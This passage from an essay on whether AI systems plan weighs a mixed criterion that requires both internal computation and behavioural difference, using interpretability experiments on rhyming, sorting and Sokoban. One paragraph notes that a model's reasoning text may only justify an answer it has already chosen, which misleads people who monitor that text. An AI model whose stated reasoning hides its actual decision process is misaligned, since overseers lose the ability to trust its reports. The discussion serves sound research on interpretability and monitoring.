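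That is plausible, but the suggestion comes from the prompt, and Nainani and colleagues would classify a target that already appears in the prompt as "can't say". The model can also keep returning to the suggestion as it writes, so the suggestion might bias each step a little even if the model never chose an answer in advance. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers could prevent the model from attending to the suggestion once it starts writing. If its reasoning still leads to the suggested answer, the model probably stored that answer elsewhere before it began.

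Rationalised text may still influence the answer, because a model could start with a suggestion, write a justification for it and then rely on that justification when it answers. An internal criterion therefore has to cover both text and activations, and establish which one controls the other. This also matters for monitoring, because people can read a plan that the model carries out through its text, but the text may mislead them if it only justifies an answer the model has already chosen.

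### Requiring both

On a mixed view, planning requires both a particular kind of internal computation and a difference in behaviour. The system must represent something it has not yet reached and use that representation to work out its steps. Doing so must also make it act differently, in at least some situations, from a system that relies on habit or stored answers.

The lookup-table machine behaves well enough to count as planning but lacks the internal mechanism. A language model that encodes a rhyme at the line break but never uses it fails the behavioural test, because the encoding doesn't affect what it writes. A representation of a goal need not change behaviour every time. A robot that knows where the North Pole is can be planning as it crosses open ice, if it would find a way around a crevasse. A chess network that sometimes overrules its look-ahead can also count, because the look-ahead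 changes its move in other positions.

The causal criteria for language models already require some change in output. The mixed view should also require that the change makes the steps suit the target. When researchers steered Qwen-3 models towards a new rhyme, the words before it changed but did not lead up to it any better, which is not the kind of change that planning should produce.

Nainani and colleagues' digit-arranging problem is a clearer example. The instruction-tuned model began its program with the name of the list, apparently because it was about to sort the list. When the researchers suppressed features for "sort", the model started a different program, which failed every test. The Sokoban experiment that added a missing step to the agent's plan is stronger evidence because it improved the agent's behaviour instead of damaging it.

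Behaviour is often a good guide to whether a system plans. The signs proposed by Guez and colleagues, such as better play with extra time, help to identify where a mechanism is worth looking for. A behaviourist might object that a difference in behaviour should be enough by itself, but any set of tests is finite. Counting moves would expose the wasteful rule for stacking blocks, but not a better rule that wasted no moves on the problems tested. Knowing the mechanism helps to predict what a system will do on untested problems.

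The mixed view makes planning harder to establish because it requires evidence from both internal computation and behaviour. When either is missing, the question should stay open. Hanna and Ameisen have only behavioural evidence for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen-3 model, so on this view their results do not settle whether it plans.
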